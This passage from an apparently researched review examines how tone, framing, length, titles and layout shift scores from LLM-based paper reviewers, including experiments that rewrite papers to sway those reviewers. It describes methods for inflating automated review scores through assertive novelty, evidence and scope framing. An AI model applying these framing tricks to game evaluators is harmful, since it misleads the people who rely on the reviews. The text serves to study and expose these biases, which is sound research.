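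There is some evidence that assertive wording itself raises scores. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, which also varied how assertively papers claimed novelty, assertive versions scored 0.19 points higher than the originals and cautious ones scored 0.35 lower. Part of the gain may come from the rewriting itself, and the loss is nearly twice as large. Overall, the evidence suggests that heavy hedging lowers a paper's score by between about a tenth of a point and a full point, depending on the model, and that extra assertiveness raises it little and sometimes lowers it.

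### Might a cautious paper deserve its lower score?

Part of the penalty may be a fair response to weaker claims. The main reason to suspect this is that the cautious versions scored low on AlignScore, a measure of factual consistency. But Macharla Vasu and colleagues argue that AlignScore is itself sensitive to hedges and boosters, since deleting those words raised the score from 0.895 to 0.935.

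This only partly answers the doubt. The confident versions scored 0.965 with or without the deletion, and the gap between them and the cautious versions shrank from 0.070 to 0.030. The amount of rewording does not explain the remaining gap, because the native-sounding versions kept fewer sentences intact than the cautious ones (57% against 72%) and still scored 0.963. Something in the cautious versions besides the listed words lowers their consistency with the originals. The printed samples suggest a possible cause. Where the original describes a framework "preserving" a paper's content, the cautious version describes it as "seeking to preserve" that content. This phrase weakens the claim, but a list of single words such as "may" and "likely" will probably miss it.

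All six models scored the confident versions higher on soundness, significance and evidence. The cautious versions' lower significance scores are defensible, since a paper that claims less may contribute less.

The change in the evidence score is much harder to justify. The review prompt defines this score as how convincingly the experiments support the claims, and the same experiments support a modest claim better than a bold one. A reviewer who applied that definition would have scored the cautious version the same or higher. The soundness score should not have changed much either, because the method was the same, although the prompt's definition of soundness does include being "clearly explained".

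Confident wording also changed the written reviews. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had another model list what each review praised and criticised. Reviews of the confident versions were more favourable about presentation, methodology, theory and contribution. The change in comments on presentation was almost uncorrelated with the change in overall rating (0.04), so the models seem to have judged the science more favourably rather than simply raising the rating for better writing.

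### Do newer models behave the same way?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than the six in this study, and no published experiment seems to have repeated the full comparison with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2 as the reviewer. The closest evidence points in the opposite direction.

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. Each model rewrote every paragraph twice, once when asked only to polish it and once when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The second request produced many more qualifications, such as statements that a result does not by itself establish a conclusion. Two reviewer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored these more heavily qualified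 versions 0.69 to 1.29 points higher than the polished ones, depending on which model wrote them.

The two requests changed more than the qualifications, so Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the qualifying words. Both reviewers scored the trimmed paragraphs lower than the originals, by an average of 0.82 points overall and 1.12 for soundness.

Part of that drop may be due to lost text. Overall scores fell by 0.41 points when trimming removed less than 15% of the words and by 1.24 when it removed more than 23%. But removing cautious wording lowered scores even with the lighter trimming, whereas the earlier experiments suggested it would raise them.

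Several differences could explain the conflict. A reviewer might value a sentence that says exactly what a result fails to show, but mark down a "may" or "appears to" in every other line. The reviewers in this experiment also saw only one paragraph, and were told to judge soundness by whether the claims match the evidence in that paragraph. With so little evidence, almost any broad claim looks unsupported. The newer models may also simply respond to wording differently. The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters. Giving Claude Sonnet 5 the full papers from Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment would be an easy way to start.

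Whatever the cause, qualifications that told a careful reader nothing new seem to have raised scores this time. Two doctoral students checked 60 of the added qualifications against the full papers, and both judged 36 redundant and 16 warranted. Excessive caution was a more common criticism in reviews of GPT-6 Astra's more defensive paragraphs, but even the reviews with this criticism gave those paragraphs higher scores than the polished ones. An author who removed qualifications to please an automated reviewer might lose points with Claude Sonnet 5.

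Results are also likely to shift between models for other reasons. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) finds that verdicts on the same papers drift across successive models. When the prompt asked for a percentile without a rating, the median was 65 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 41 with Claude Opus 5.5. With a stricter reviewer, hedges would flip different decisions even if they lowered scores by the same number of points.

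Newer models also criticise different parts of a paper. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, had four recent GPT and Claude models review 800 conference papers with long appendices. In nearly every case, about half or more of the weaknesses a model listed drew at least partly on the appendix. The share was around 60–70% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with less than 30% for the older GPT-5. Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed everything after each paper's references, so their reviewers never saw an appendix. A model that finds most of its objections in the appendix may pay less attention to how confidently the introduction is written. Tone may also still affect the overall rating, even if the listed weaknesses come from elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues did not vary the wording of the papers, so their results can't distinguish between these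 possibilities.

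## Which ways of framing a paper move the score most?

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, by Ming Li, Chenguang Wang and colleagues, tested six framing choices one at a time. How strongly a paper emphasises its evidence affected the score most, followed by how new it claims to be and how widely it claims to apply. For example, an author can praise the results in a paragraph or leave them in a table without comment, present the method as new or as a variation on an old one, and say that it works "for images" or "on three image datasets". An author can make these changes without altering the hedges and boosters that Macharla Vasu and colleagues varied.

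### Six dimensions, each pushed both ways

Li and colleagues took 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human rating, so the sample runs evenly from very weak papers to very strong ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in 12 versions, one positive and one negative for each of six dimensions. "Positive" refers only to the direction of a change, such as toward fancier vocabulary, because nobody knew in advance whether reviewers would like it.

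Here is what the changes might look like in an invented paper about choosing which images to train a classifier on.

| Dimension | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | "Our method beats the baseline on all three datasets, by up to 1.4 points." | "The table lists the accuracy of both methods on the three datasets." |
| Novelty stance | "We introduce a new way to choose training images." | "We explore a variation on existing ways to choose training images." |
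| Scope framing | "The method improves image classification." | "The method improves accuracy on the three image datasets we tested." |
| Contribution salience | "We make two contributions: a selection rule and a public implementation." | "After deriving the selection rule, we implemented it and released the code." |
| Technical register | "We select the subset that minimises expected validation loss." | "We pick the images that lead to the fewest mistakes on held-out data." |
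| Linguistic complexity | "Notwithstanding its simplicity, the procedure confers appreciable gains." | "The method is simple, but it helps." |

The experiment used 2,880 rewrites, plus 1,200 more that combined all six positive changes, in one pass or several. Five models (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) each reviewed every version under a standard prompt and again under a stricter one. The stricter prompt lowered ratings but did not make them consistently less sensitive to framing. In total, the experiment produced about 42,000 reviews and cost $29,000 in model calls.

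The table below averages over both rewriters, all five reviewers and both prompts. A weak accept is a rating of 6 or more.

| Dimension | Positive vs original | Negative vs original | Gap | Papers (of 120) rated higher in the positive version | Gap in weak accepts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 | 116 | 13 |
| Novelty stance | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 | 117 | 12 |
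| Scope framing | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 | 113 | 9 |
| Contribution salience | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 | 79 | 1 |
| Technical register | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 | 73 | 2 |
| Linguistic complexity | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 | 62 | −1 |

The first three dimensions, unlike the rest, affect the scores of nearly every paper, and their effects were about as large for papers that human reviewers had rated highly as for papers they had rated poorly. However, each paper's result averages 20 reviews of each version, so it is much more stable than the single review an author might see. Contribution salience has a real but small effect, with 79 papers scoring higher in the positive version and 37 in the negative one, a split too uneven to be due to chance. For linguistic complexity, the split was 62 to 51, which chance could easily produce.

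The vocabulary rewrites also serve as a rough control. The same rewriters produced them, and their average ratings were almost the same as the originals', so rewriting alone seems to have little effect on the score. This makes the other columns easier to interpret. Underselling a paper's novelty or scope lowers its score about twice as much as overselling raises it. For evidence framing, the two effects are equal in size.

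The weak-accept figures compare the two extremes, but an author starts from the original. Compared with the original, playing up the evidence raised the share of weak accepts by about 7 points on average. The increase differed between reviewers, even when their ratings rose by similar amounts. When Opus 4.8 played up the evidence, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both raised their ratings by about 0.2 points under the standard prompt. GPT-5.5's share of weak accepts rose from 50% to 70%, while Gemini's rose only from 98% to 100% because almost every paper had already passed.

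### Which criterion scores moved

The reviewers also scored presentation, contribution and soundness, each from 1 to 4. Only presentation is supposed to be about the writing, but it rose by at most 0.07 between the negative and positive versions in the three dimensions that mattered. Contribution rose by 0.20 to 0.26. Soundness rose by 0.19 for evidence framing, 0.18 for novelty and 0.07 for scope.

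A shift in the presentation score alone would have been harmless, and perhaps correct. A conference that thought writing counted for too much could give that score less weight. But area chairs use the soundness score to judge whether the evidence supports the claims, and if framing has affected that score, reweighting can't separate the two. An automated research system that promotes the papers with the highest soundness scores would then be selecting partly for framing.

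Some scores also moved in the wrong direction, as the evidence scores did with confident wording. Narrow framing lowered the contribution score by about 0.15, which is defensible. It should also have raised the soundness score, because a narrow claim needs less evidence, but the narrow version's soundness score did not change and the broad version's rose by 0.07 to 0.08. Similarly, framing novelty assertively raised the soundness score by just under 0.1 and framing it cautiously lowered the score by about as much, although the assertive claims had no more evidence behind them.

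### Where the models disagree

All five reviewers preferred the positive version for evidence and novelty, with either rewriter and either prompt, but the size of the preference varied a lot. For evidence framing, the average gap between the two versions was about 0.9 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.8 with GPT-5 mini, 0.6 with Qwen 3.5 Flash, 0.4 with GPT-5.5 and 0.3 with Claude Sonnet 5. The first three are small, cheap models. Stronger reviewers may be harder to sway, but five models are a small sample for judging a trend, and the two strongest still showed the effect.

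Unlike the other models, Claude Sonnet 5 usually rated papers lower after positive changes. Under the standard prompt, this happened in 11 of the 12 combinations of rewriter and positive change. When GPT-5.5 foregrounded a paper's contributions, Sonnet 5's share of weak accepts fell by 20 percentage points, from about 43%. Its ratings for the negative versions were even lower. With Opus 4.8 as the rewriter, assertive claims of novelty lowered the average rating by 0.06 points and cautious ones by 0.50. So Sonnet 5 favored the same framings as the other models, but it also seems to give papers lower ratings whenever they have been rewritten.

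The reason is unclear. This reviewer may give lower scores for some habit of machine prose, or the rewriters may damage something the other reviewers miss.

Reviewing systems also vary in how often they call a paper novel. *PRISM* reports that SEA called the contribution novel in 83% of the claims it made about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers and 41% for DeepReview. *PRISM* did not vary the framing, but a reviewer that tends to agree with authors would presumably give a higher score to a paper that makes assertive claims.

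Rewrites by Opus 4.8 also produced wider score gaps between positive and negative versions than rewrites by GPT-5.5 did. As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 also gave larger gains to Opus 4.8's positive rewrites (0.17 points on average under the standard prompt) than to its own (0.09), so reviewers favoring rewrites by their own company's models doesn't explain the difference.

### Combining the changes

Making all six changes at once helped only a little. Opus 4.8's combined rewrites gained 0.38 points on average, and GPT-5.5's gained 0.03. Opus 4.8's combined gain was well below the sum of its six separate gains, about 1.3 points, and slightly below the 0.44 points gained by its rewrites that only played up the evidence.

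There are at least two plausible reasons. A rewriter with six goals may pursue each less thoroughly. Or a paper that is assertive, broad, formal and full of signposts may start to read like a sales pitch, so the reviewer discounts it. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the scores alone.

Li and colleagues also repeated the combined rewrite on its own output. A second pass raised Opus 4.8's gain from 0.29 to 0.41 under the standard prompt and from 0.46 to 0.62 under the strict one, and a third added little. GPT-5.5's gains were still at 0.08 and 0.15 after three passes. In another variant, the rewriter's own model reviewed the first draft, and the rewriter used that review to revise it. This did slightly worse on average than a second pass with no review. GPT-5.5 was also one of the five final reviewers, and even it rated the papers revised with its own feedback slightly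 lower than those given a plain second pass.

### Low scores rose and high scores fell

The most striking pattern in the data has little to do with framing. Like the combined rewrites, the single changes tended to raise low first ratings and lower high ones, almost regardless of which change it was. These are the average changes under the standard prompt:

| First rating | Evidence played up | Evidence played down | Fancier vocabulary | Simpler vocabulary |
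|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +1.05 | +0.78 | +0.78 | +0.76 |
| 4–5 | +0.21 | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| 6–7 | +0.41 | −0.11 | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| 8–10 | −0.19 | −0.67 | −0.26 | −0.33 |

Someone who saw only the top left cell would think that playing up the evidence rescues bad papers. But the lowest-rated papers gained about three quarters as much from a change of vocabulary, in either direction, and a change of vocabulary does nothing on average. This looks like regression toward the mean. (The 6–7 row rises more than the 4–5 row because the reviewers have different averages. A 6 is a poor score from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which averages 7.7, and a good one from Claude Sonnet 5, which averages 5.2.)

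GPT-5.5's ratings show how much noise this would take. It gave every original a 3, 5, 6 or 8, with an average of 5.38 and a standard deviation of about 1.04. Suppose that 30% of the variance in those ratings is luck. The expected second scores are then

- first rated 3: 5.38 + 0.7 × (3 − 5.38) ≈ 3.71, a gain of 0.71
- first rated 8: 5.38 + 0.7 × (8 − 5.38) ≈ 7.21, a loss of 0.79

In the vocabulary rewrites, papers that GPT-5.5 had rated 3 gained 0.69 on average, and those it had rated 8 lost 0.80. The 30% comes from fitting these same numbers, and only 12 papers had a 3 and 5 had an 8, so the close match is partly luck. Still, one value fits both ends, and it is plausible. It implies that GPT-5.5's ratings of the same paper vary between readings with a standard deviation of 0.57, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Noise could therefore produce nearly all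 of the gains and losses, at least for GPT-5.5. The most direct check would be to have it review the unchanged originals a second time.

In every row of the table, rewrites that played the evidence up scored 0.28 to 0.53 points higher than those that played it down. Noise in the first score cannot explain this gap, because it cancels when one score change is subtracted from the other.

In the same comparison, about 24% of the reviews that had first given a 4 or 5 reached a weak accept after a vocabulary rewrite, roughly what chance variation between reviews would produce. The figure was 36% after a rewrite that played up the evidence and 17% after one that played it down. Of the reviews that had first given a 6 or 7, 12% fell below a weak accept after a vocabulary rewrite, 10% after one that played up the evidence and 21% after one that played it down.

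### Did the rewrites only change the framing?

The experiment's main weakness is that framing is hardest to distinguish from content in the dimensions with the largest effects. Broadening a paper's scope comes close to changing its claims, while using fancier vocabulary does not.

Li and colleagues told the rewriters to preserve the findings and meaning, but let them reword results, captions and tables. The automatic checks covered only structure, so they would miss a change from "beats the baseline on two of three datasets" to "beats the baseline". The dimensions also overlap, since a rewriter that makes a paper sound more novel will probably remove some hedges.

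This problem is worst for evidence framing. A rewriter told to emphasise comparisons might point out that raising accuracy from 69.8% to 71.2% cuts errors by nearly 5%. The original numbers imply this, but a reviewer that had not worked it out would learn something about the results. A rewriter might also make results harder to compare by dropping a column of differences from a table. A reviewer would be right to respond at least a little to either change. Opus 4.8's wider gaps are therefore ambiguous, since it may have been better at framing or may just have changed the content more. Stricter rules would not remove the problem entirely. Yang and colleagues barred their rewriter from changing tables or numerical results, and human readers still found the main claims partly changed.

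The 0.59-point gap for evidence framing probably overestimates the effect of framing alone, by an unknown amount. The results for novelty and scope show a fault in the reviewers whether the rewrites changed the framing or the claims themselves. If the rewriters did inflate the claims, a careful reviewer should have lowered its soundness scores for the inflated versions, but these reviewers raised them.

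*RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a method that takes a claim from a paper's abstract or introduction, finds the evidence for it elsewhere in the paper, and scores how far the wording goes beyond that evidence. Running it on both versions of each paper would help show how much the claims changed, including whether the assertive and broad versions had become overclaims. It would not detect whether a negative version had left out a result.

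## Do longer papers, and small cues such as titles and layout, score higher?

The suspicion that automated reviewers favour long papers comes from research on chatbots. Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and by 2023 it was clear that these judges favoured long ones. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude usually preferred the padded answers, but GPT-4 mostly did not. *Surface or Substance?* (Al-Amodi, 2026) cites a later finding that GPT-4 agreed with people less often when the people preferred the shorter answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) showed that asking a model to be more verbose could raise its score on a popular benchmark, and introduced a statistical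 correction for length.

Length may affect the scores of papers differently from those of chat answers. A chat judge typically compares two answers to a question, and a longer answer is often more helpful, whereas an automated reviewer typically reads one paper and scores it on a form with questions about soundness and contribution. Conferences also limit the length of the main text, though usually not of the appendix. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for seven research areas, where the standard deviation of length was only 11–13% of the average for the main text, compared with 31–40% for whole documents. Long papers at a conference like ICLR are therefore mostly those with long appendices.

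### Abstracts

The largest study of length looked only at abstracts. Kousha and Thelwall compared ChatGPT's scores with expert scores from the UK's national research assessment, and tested whether each correlated with abstract length in 34 fields. ChatGPT saw each article's title and abstract and scored the research from 1 to 4. Its scores correlated positively with abstract length in 22 fields and negatively in 7, whereas the experts' scores correlated positively in 3 and negatively in 12.

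The correlation between abstract length and ChatGPT's scores was 0.22 in history, 0.21 in philosophy and 0.19 in English, but −0.19 in biological sciences and −0.31 in clinical medicine. These correlations are modest. At 0.22, abstract length accounts for about 5% of the variation in how the articles rank.

The results for linguistic complexity were more consistent across fields. Kousha and Thelwall measured it with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which combines words per sentence with syllables per word. More complex abstracts tended to get higher ChatGPT scores in 23 fields and lower scores in one, whereas experts tended to score them higher in 9 fields and lower in 6. In engineering, the correlation between complexity and score was 0.22 for ChatGPT and 0.07 for the experts.

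The comparison probably understates how sensitive the experts were to style. The assessment body destroyed the scores of individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall gave each article the average score of the department that submitted it, which weakens any correlation. They also checked 3,000 health and life science articles for which Thelwall had estimated individual scores himself, and the difference remained. In clinical medicine, complexity had a correlation of 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.12 with Thelwall's.

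None of these correlations shows that length raised a score. Abstracts that report more findings need more words, and longer abstracts gave ChatGPT more evidence to judge. *Nature* and *Science* require short abstracts, so if ChatGPT rates the research they publish highly, short abstracts will go with high scores in biology even if length itself has no effect. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that word limits and structured abstracts in medical journals may explain the negative correlation in clinical medicine.

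### Whole papers

Studies of whole papers report conflicting correlations between length and score. Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, ran 1,000 papers through three reviewing systems based on GPT-4o and sorted them into six groups by length. The share of papers with positive ratings rose with length, especially in two of the systems. They did not adjust for quality, so the longer papers may simply have been better. *MMReview* (2025) reports the same trend, but human scores did not follow it closely, which makes quality a less likely explanation. However, its papers came from several disciplines, which may differ in both length and scoring habits.

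Qin and colleagues found the reverse when they compared four models with human reviewers on 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024. They measured the gap between a model's rating and the average human rating. For each feature, they compared the third of papers with the most of it to the third with the least, adjusting for research area, author characteristics and the human rating predicted from the paper's text. The table shows how much larger the gap was, in rating points, for the papers with more of each feature.

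| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of main text | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Appendix as share of paper | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.17 |
| Formulas per 1,000 characters | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| Length of title | +0.91 | +0.83 | +0.74 | +0.76 |

The title and formula results are significant for all four models, the appendix result for all but Gemini, and the main-text result for Claude and DeepSeek only.

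The models could have rated longer papers higher and still produced these negative figures. Suppose people rate papers with short appendices 5 on average and papers with long ones 6, and a model that compresses its scores into a narrower range gives them 7.0 and 7.3. The model rates the longer papers higher, but it overrates them by 1.3 points and the shorter ones by 2.0, a difference of −0.7. The four models probably did compress their scores, since they overrated the papers people liked least by 2.4 to 3.2 points and middling papers by 1.2 to 1.7. The adjustment for predicted human ratings should remove some of this effect, but the prediction left out the appendices. Ye and colleagues' trend and Qin and colleagues' figures could therefore both be right.

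Likewise, if people rate papers with long titles lower, a model that ignores titles will still show a positive figure. The title effect is also larger than the 0.59-point gap that Li and colleagues got by rewriting whole papers to play their evidence up or down, so differences between the papers themselves probably explain much of it.

### Removing and adding text

Experiments that remove text test length more directly, though they usually remove information too. Ye and colleagues also gave their three reviewing systems only part of each paper, with these average ratings:

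| System | Title only | Title, abstract and introduction | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Review | 4.35 | 5.11 | 5.34 |
| The AI Scientist | 2.96 | 3.36 | 3.41 |
| AgentReview | 4.83 | 5.76 | 5.82 |

Cutting everything after the introduction lowered scores by between 0.05 and 0.23 points. This is a serious failing in the reviewers, which barely penalised the loss of the methods and results, but it also suggests that any effect of length is small. The cut makes a paper much shorter and removes its evidence, and both changes should lower the score from a reviewer that favours length. Together they lowered it by less than a quarter of a point, so length alone probably doesn't explain much of the trend among complete papers.

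Newer models don't seem to react strongly either. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, removed the experiments section and every table from 60 recent papers and asked three Claude models for a percentile score from 0 to 100. Scores fell by less than 10 points with every model. The same reasoning applies, but this result sets a looser limit on any effect of length. A paper without experiments also gives a reviewer fewer details to criticise, which could offset part of the loss.

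*MMReview* reports a milder cut, removing reference lists. This brought overall ratings closer to human ones but made the soundness and presentation scores less accurate. *MMReview* suggests that the shorter text may have reduced a bias towards length, but the scores may also have changed because a paper without references is visibly incomplete.

Adding information seems to raise scores. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) reports that health and life science articles generally scored higher when models read the full text instead of the title and abstract. Al-Amodi made a much smaller change, adding numbers to ICLR abstracts or removing them. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell by 2.0 points out of 100 when numbers were removed and rose by 1.6 when they were added to abstracts that had none. Al-Amodi treats this as a change in presentation only, but "improved accuracy by 23%"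 gives a reader more information than "improved accuracy", so there was some reason for the score to change.

With the newest models, a longer appendix could even hurt a paper by giving them more to criticise. Ghosh and colleagues found that human reviewers drew 8.4% of their criticisms at least partly from the appendix, compared with an average of 62% for the four models they tested. Human reviewers' criticisms also became rarer towards the end of an appendix, while the models' did not. But they counted criticisms and did not look at ratings, and a model might list just as many weaknesses for a shorter paper by finding them elsewhere.

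### Titles

*TitleTrap* (Du, 2025) tested the effect of titles by changing the title while keeping the abstract fixed. GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 abstracts for imaginary papers on computer vision and language processing, each with three titles. One had a brand name and a colon ("VisionNet: A Comprehensive Architecture for Visual Recognition"), one was a plain description ("VisionNet as a Comprehensive Architecture for Visual Recognition"), and one was a question. GPT-4o and Claude rated each title from 1 to 5 for clarity, originality and significance, then chose the strongest.

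The models chose the branded title in more than 80% of cases. When they saw the abstract, Claude chose the branded title in 100% of cases and GPT-4o in 99%. Without the abstract, Claude chose it in 73% of cases and GPT-4o in 66%, and nearly all the other choices were titles phrased as questions. Plain titles received the lowest scores and were almost never chosen.

Du showed the models all three titles in one prompt and asked them to rate the titles, so the experiment doesn't test Du's conclusion that title style can significantly shift review scores. The models knew they were comparing names for the same paper, and a reviewer can think "VisionNet:" is a better title than "VisionNet as" and still give the paper the same rating. The branded title also seems to have been option A every time, and model judges sometimes favour an option because of its position. A better test would have models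 separately review full versions of a paper that differ only in their titles.

### Layout

Layout has had even less attention. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) reports that typos and disorganised text lowered the overall rating by an average of 0.04 points, which was not significant. Leaving out key details of the method lowered it by only 0.07 points, so the small effect of poor presentation probably reflects a general insensitivity to flaws rather than a sound focus on content.

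*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that supplying figures along with the text raised one model's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points. This result is also hard to interpret, because figures add information as well as making a paper look better. Some experimenters who plant flaws in papers use harmless layout edits as a control, and these edits had almost no effect on scores on average.

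### How this compares with the evidence on tone

The evidence that length affects scores is much weaker than the evidence that tone does. Several teams have changed the tone or framing of real papers, kept the research as constant as they could, and measured the change in rating. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also kept the length about the same, so length does not explain the penalty they found for hedging. Researchers studying length have either compared different papers or removed text along with the evidence in it. No one seems to have published an experiment that pads a full paper the way Zheng and colleagues padded chat answers.

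Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, found that abstracts with phrases such as "the first attempt" scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on the four-point scale. Alone, this correlation is no better evidence of an effect than the one between abstract length and score, because papers that claim to be new may actually be more original. But Li and colleagues' rewriting experiment also found that assertive claims of novelty raise ratings on average, and no such experiment supports the correlation with length.

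One way to run it would be to have the same rewriter produce three versions of each paper:

- **A:** reworded, at the original length
- **B:** 30% longer, with the extra text restating points the paper already makes
- **C:** 30% longer, with the extra text giving real details that A and B leave out, such as further results from the authors

The difference B − A would measure the effect of length alone, and C − B would measure the effect of information at equal length. If length itself raises scores, B should score well above A and close to C. If only information raises them, B should score about the same as A, or lower, because padding makes a paper tedious to read. A lower presentation score for B would be fair, so the soundness score is the better test of bias.

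People would have to check that the padding in B adds no facts and no stronger claims. With a reviewer as consistent as Claude Sonnet 4.6, 500 papers would be enough to detect a length effect of 0.1 points. Experimenters should also put the padding in the main text of some papers and in the appendix of others, since authors have room to add it in the appendix and the newest models draw many of their objections from there.

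## Is rewarding presentation a fault, and do human reviewers do it too?

The experiments so far treat any change in a merit score as an error if the research stayed the same. That assumption can be challenged, because some responses to presentation are reasonable and human reviewers respond to it too.

### The case for letting presentation count

Clear writing helps readers find the main result and understand what supports it. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists clarity among five criteria that recur in the reviewing guidelines of major AI conferences and of publishers such as *Nature* and Elsevier. By that standard, models may give too little weight to writing. Nearly all of the 12 models in the study devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than human reviewers did, and for GPT-5-mini the gap was 20 percentage points.

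Rewarding a confident tone is harder to defend, but honest authors do hedge when their evidence is weak. In a hypothetical set of 200 papers, half have strong evidence and half have weak evidence, and 30 of the strong papers and 60 of the weak ones are heavily hedged. A reader who knows only a paper's tone should put the chance of strong evidence at 33% (30 in 90) if the paper is hedged and 64% (70 in 110) if it is confident. A reviewer that marks down hedging in this example is using real information about the strength of the evidence.

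A paper's tone is most useful as evidence to someone who has read only the abstract. A reviewer with the whole paper can check the results table for the size of the gain and how much it varies between runs, and after that a "may" in the introduction should add little. It could still add something, because authors know things they leave out, such as a fourth dataset on which the method failed.

The bigger problem is that authors can now change a paper's tone at will. Suppose each of the 60 hedged weak papers gets a more confident rewrite for 25 cents. Now 170 papers sound confident, but only 70 of them (41%) have strong evidence, while all 30 papers that are still hedged are strong. A reviewer that still prefers confident papers is now favoring the group with the smaller share of strong papers. If everyone buys a rewrite, all 200 papers sound alike and tone carries no information.

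The rewriting experiments resemble that last case, since the experimenters chose the tone independently of the research. The reviewer had no way to detect this, so its response to hedging might have been sensible for ordinary papers and still be easy to exploit.

Baumann and colleagues accept that a model can make a paper more readable. They object to fully automated rewriting because it adds no experiments, aims at the reviewer's preferences and pushes papers towards a single style. These are good reasons to worry about the incentives, but a clearer paper may still deserve a higher score.

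### Telling a fair response from a fault

Three questions separate most of the cases:

- Which score moved, the one for presentation or the one for soundness?
- Could the reviewer have checked the evidence? If the paper contains the tables and methods, the reviewer has little excuse for relying on tone.
- Would the same change sway a careful expert with time to read the paper?

The penalty for hedging that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found does badly on all three criteria. Hedging lowered the evidence score, even though the experiments were available to check and a careful expert would have had no reason to lower that score. The higher clarity scores for native-sounding English pass because the soundness scores hardly changed.

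Overall ratings are harder to judge, since conferences can legitimately count good writing towards acceptance. *Content and communication*, an article on how reviewers comment on writing, recommends that journals clearly separate content criteria from writing criteria, so that reviewers can concentrate on what they are competent to judge. Separate scores make the fault visible, but the rewriting experiments showed that they don't prevent it.

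The last question is about a careful expert rather than a typical reviewer, so if busy human reviewers also mark down hedged papers, that is a fault in them too. Their behaviour does matter for judging whether automated review would make things worse.

### What human reviewers do

The best human experiment on whole papers comes from economics. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) took 30 papers by PhD students in New Zealand, most of whom were not native English speakers. Two professional editors spent a total of six hours on each paper, concentrating on the title, abstract and introduction, and the students checked that the edits had not changed the meaning. Then 30 economists each judged five original papers and the edited versions of five others, without knowing that anyone had edited them.

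The economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale, or 0.2 standard deviations. They were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a conference. The gains were particularly large for papers that were originally badly written.

So human experts respond to writing, but much of this response may be fair. The economists judged overall quality rather than scoring soundness separately, and the editing may have helped them find the contribution. They also spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, which is realistic for a conference screening but leaves little time to check the evidence. Feld and colleagues describe one earlier experiment of this kind, in which Armstrong (1980) rewrote the conclusions of four management papers and experts rated the better-written versions lower. They attribute the conflicting result partly to the earlier experiment's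 small size and weaker design.

The evidence on non-native English is thinner. In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) asked researchers to rate the scientific quality of four short abstracts on a five-point scale. To make the versions in non-standard English, one person translated the abstracts into Chinese and another translated them back, producing phrases such as "development of the tone in bilingual child". Politzer-Ahles and colleagues then corrected any changes to the science.

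Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call their results inconclusive, which seems right. Only 37 people rated all four abstracts, and another 16 rated some. Because of a mistake in the survey setup, two of the abstracts never appeared in non-standard English. Of the two that appeared in both versions, only one got clearly lower ratings in non-standard English. The planned analysis found lower ratings for non-standard English (*p* = 0.048), but the result was no longer significant without the people who had skipped some abstracts (*p* = 0.18).

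Comparing this result with the models' indifference to non-native-sounding English doesn't show that models are fairer, because Macharla Vasu and colleagues barred grammatical errors from their rewrites, while these abstracts were full of them.

Journal records cover real decisions, but they can't separate the effect of the prose from other influences. Saposnik, Ovbiagele and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of English proficiency and research funding on acceptance of submitted articles*, studied submissions to the medical journal *Stroke*. As Macharla Vasu and colleagues summarise the study, papers from non-English-speaking countries received lower priority scores and were less likely to be accepted, even after adjustment for possible confounders. But countries also differ in research money and reputation. The American Society for Microbiology's *Linguistic Bias and the Science Lost in Translation*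 notes that the perceived wealth of an author's country may affect ratings, and that hiding authors' identities evened those ratings out. Hiding identities doesn't change the English, so where it removes the gap, the prose was probably not the main cause.

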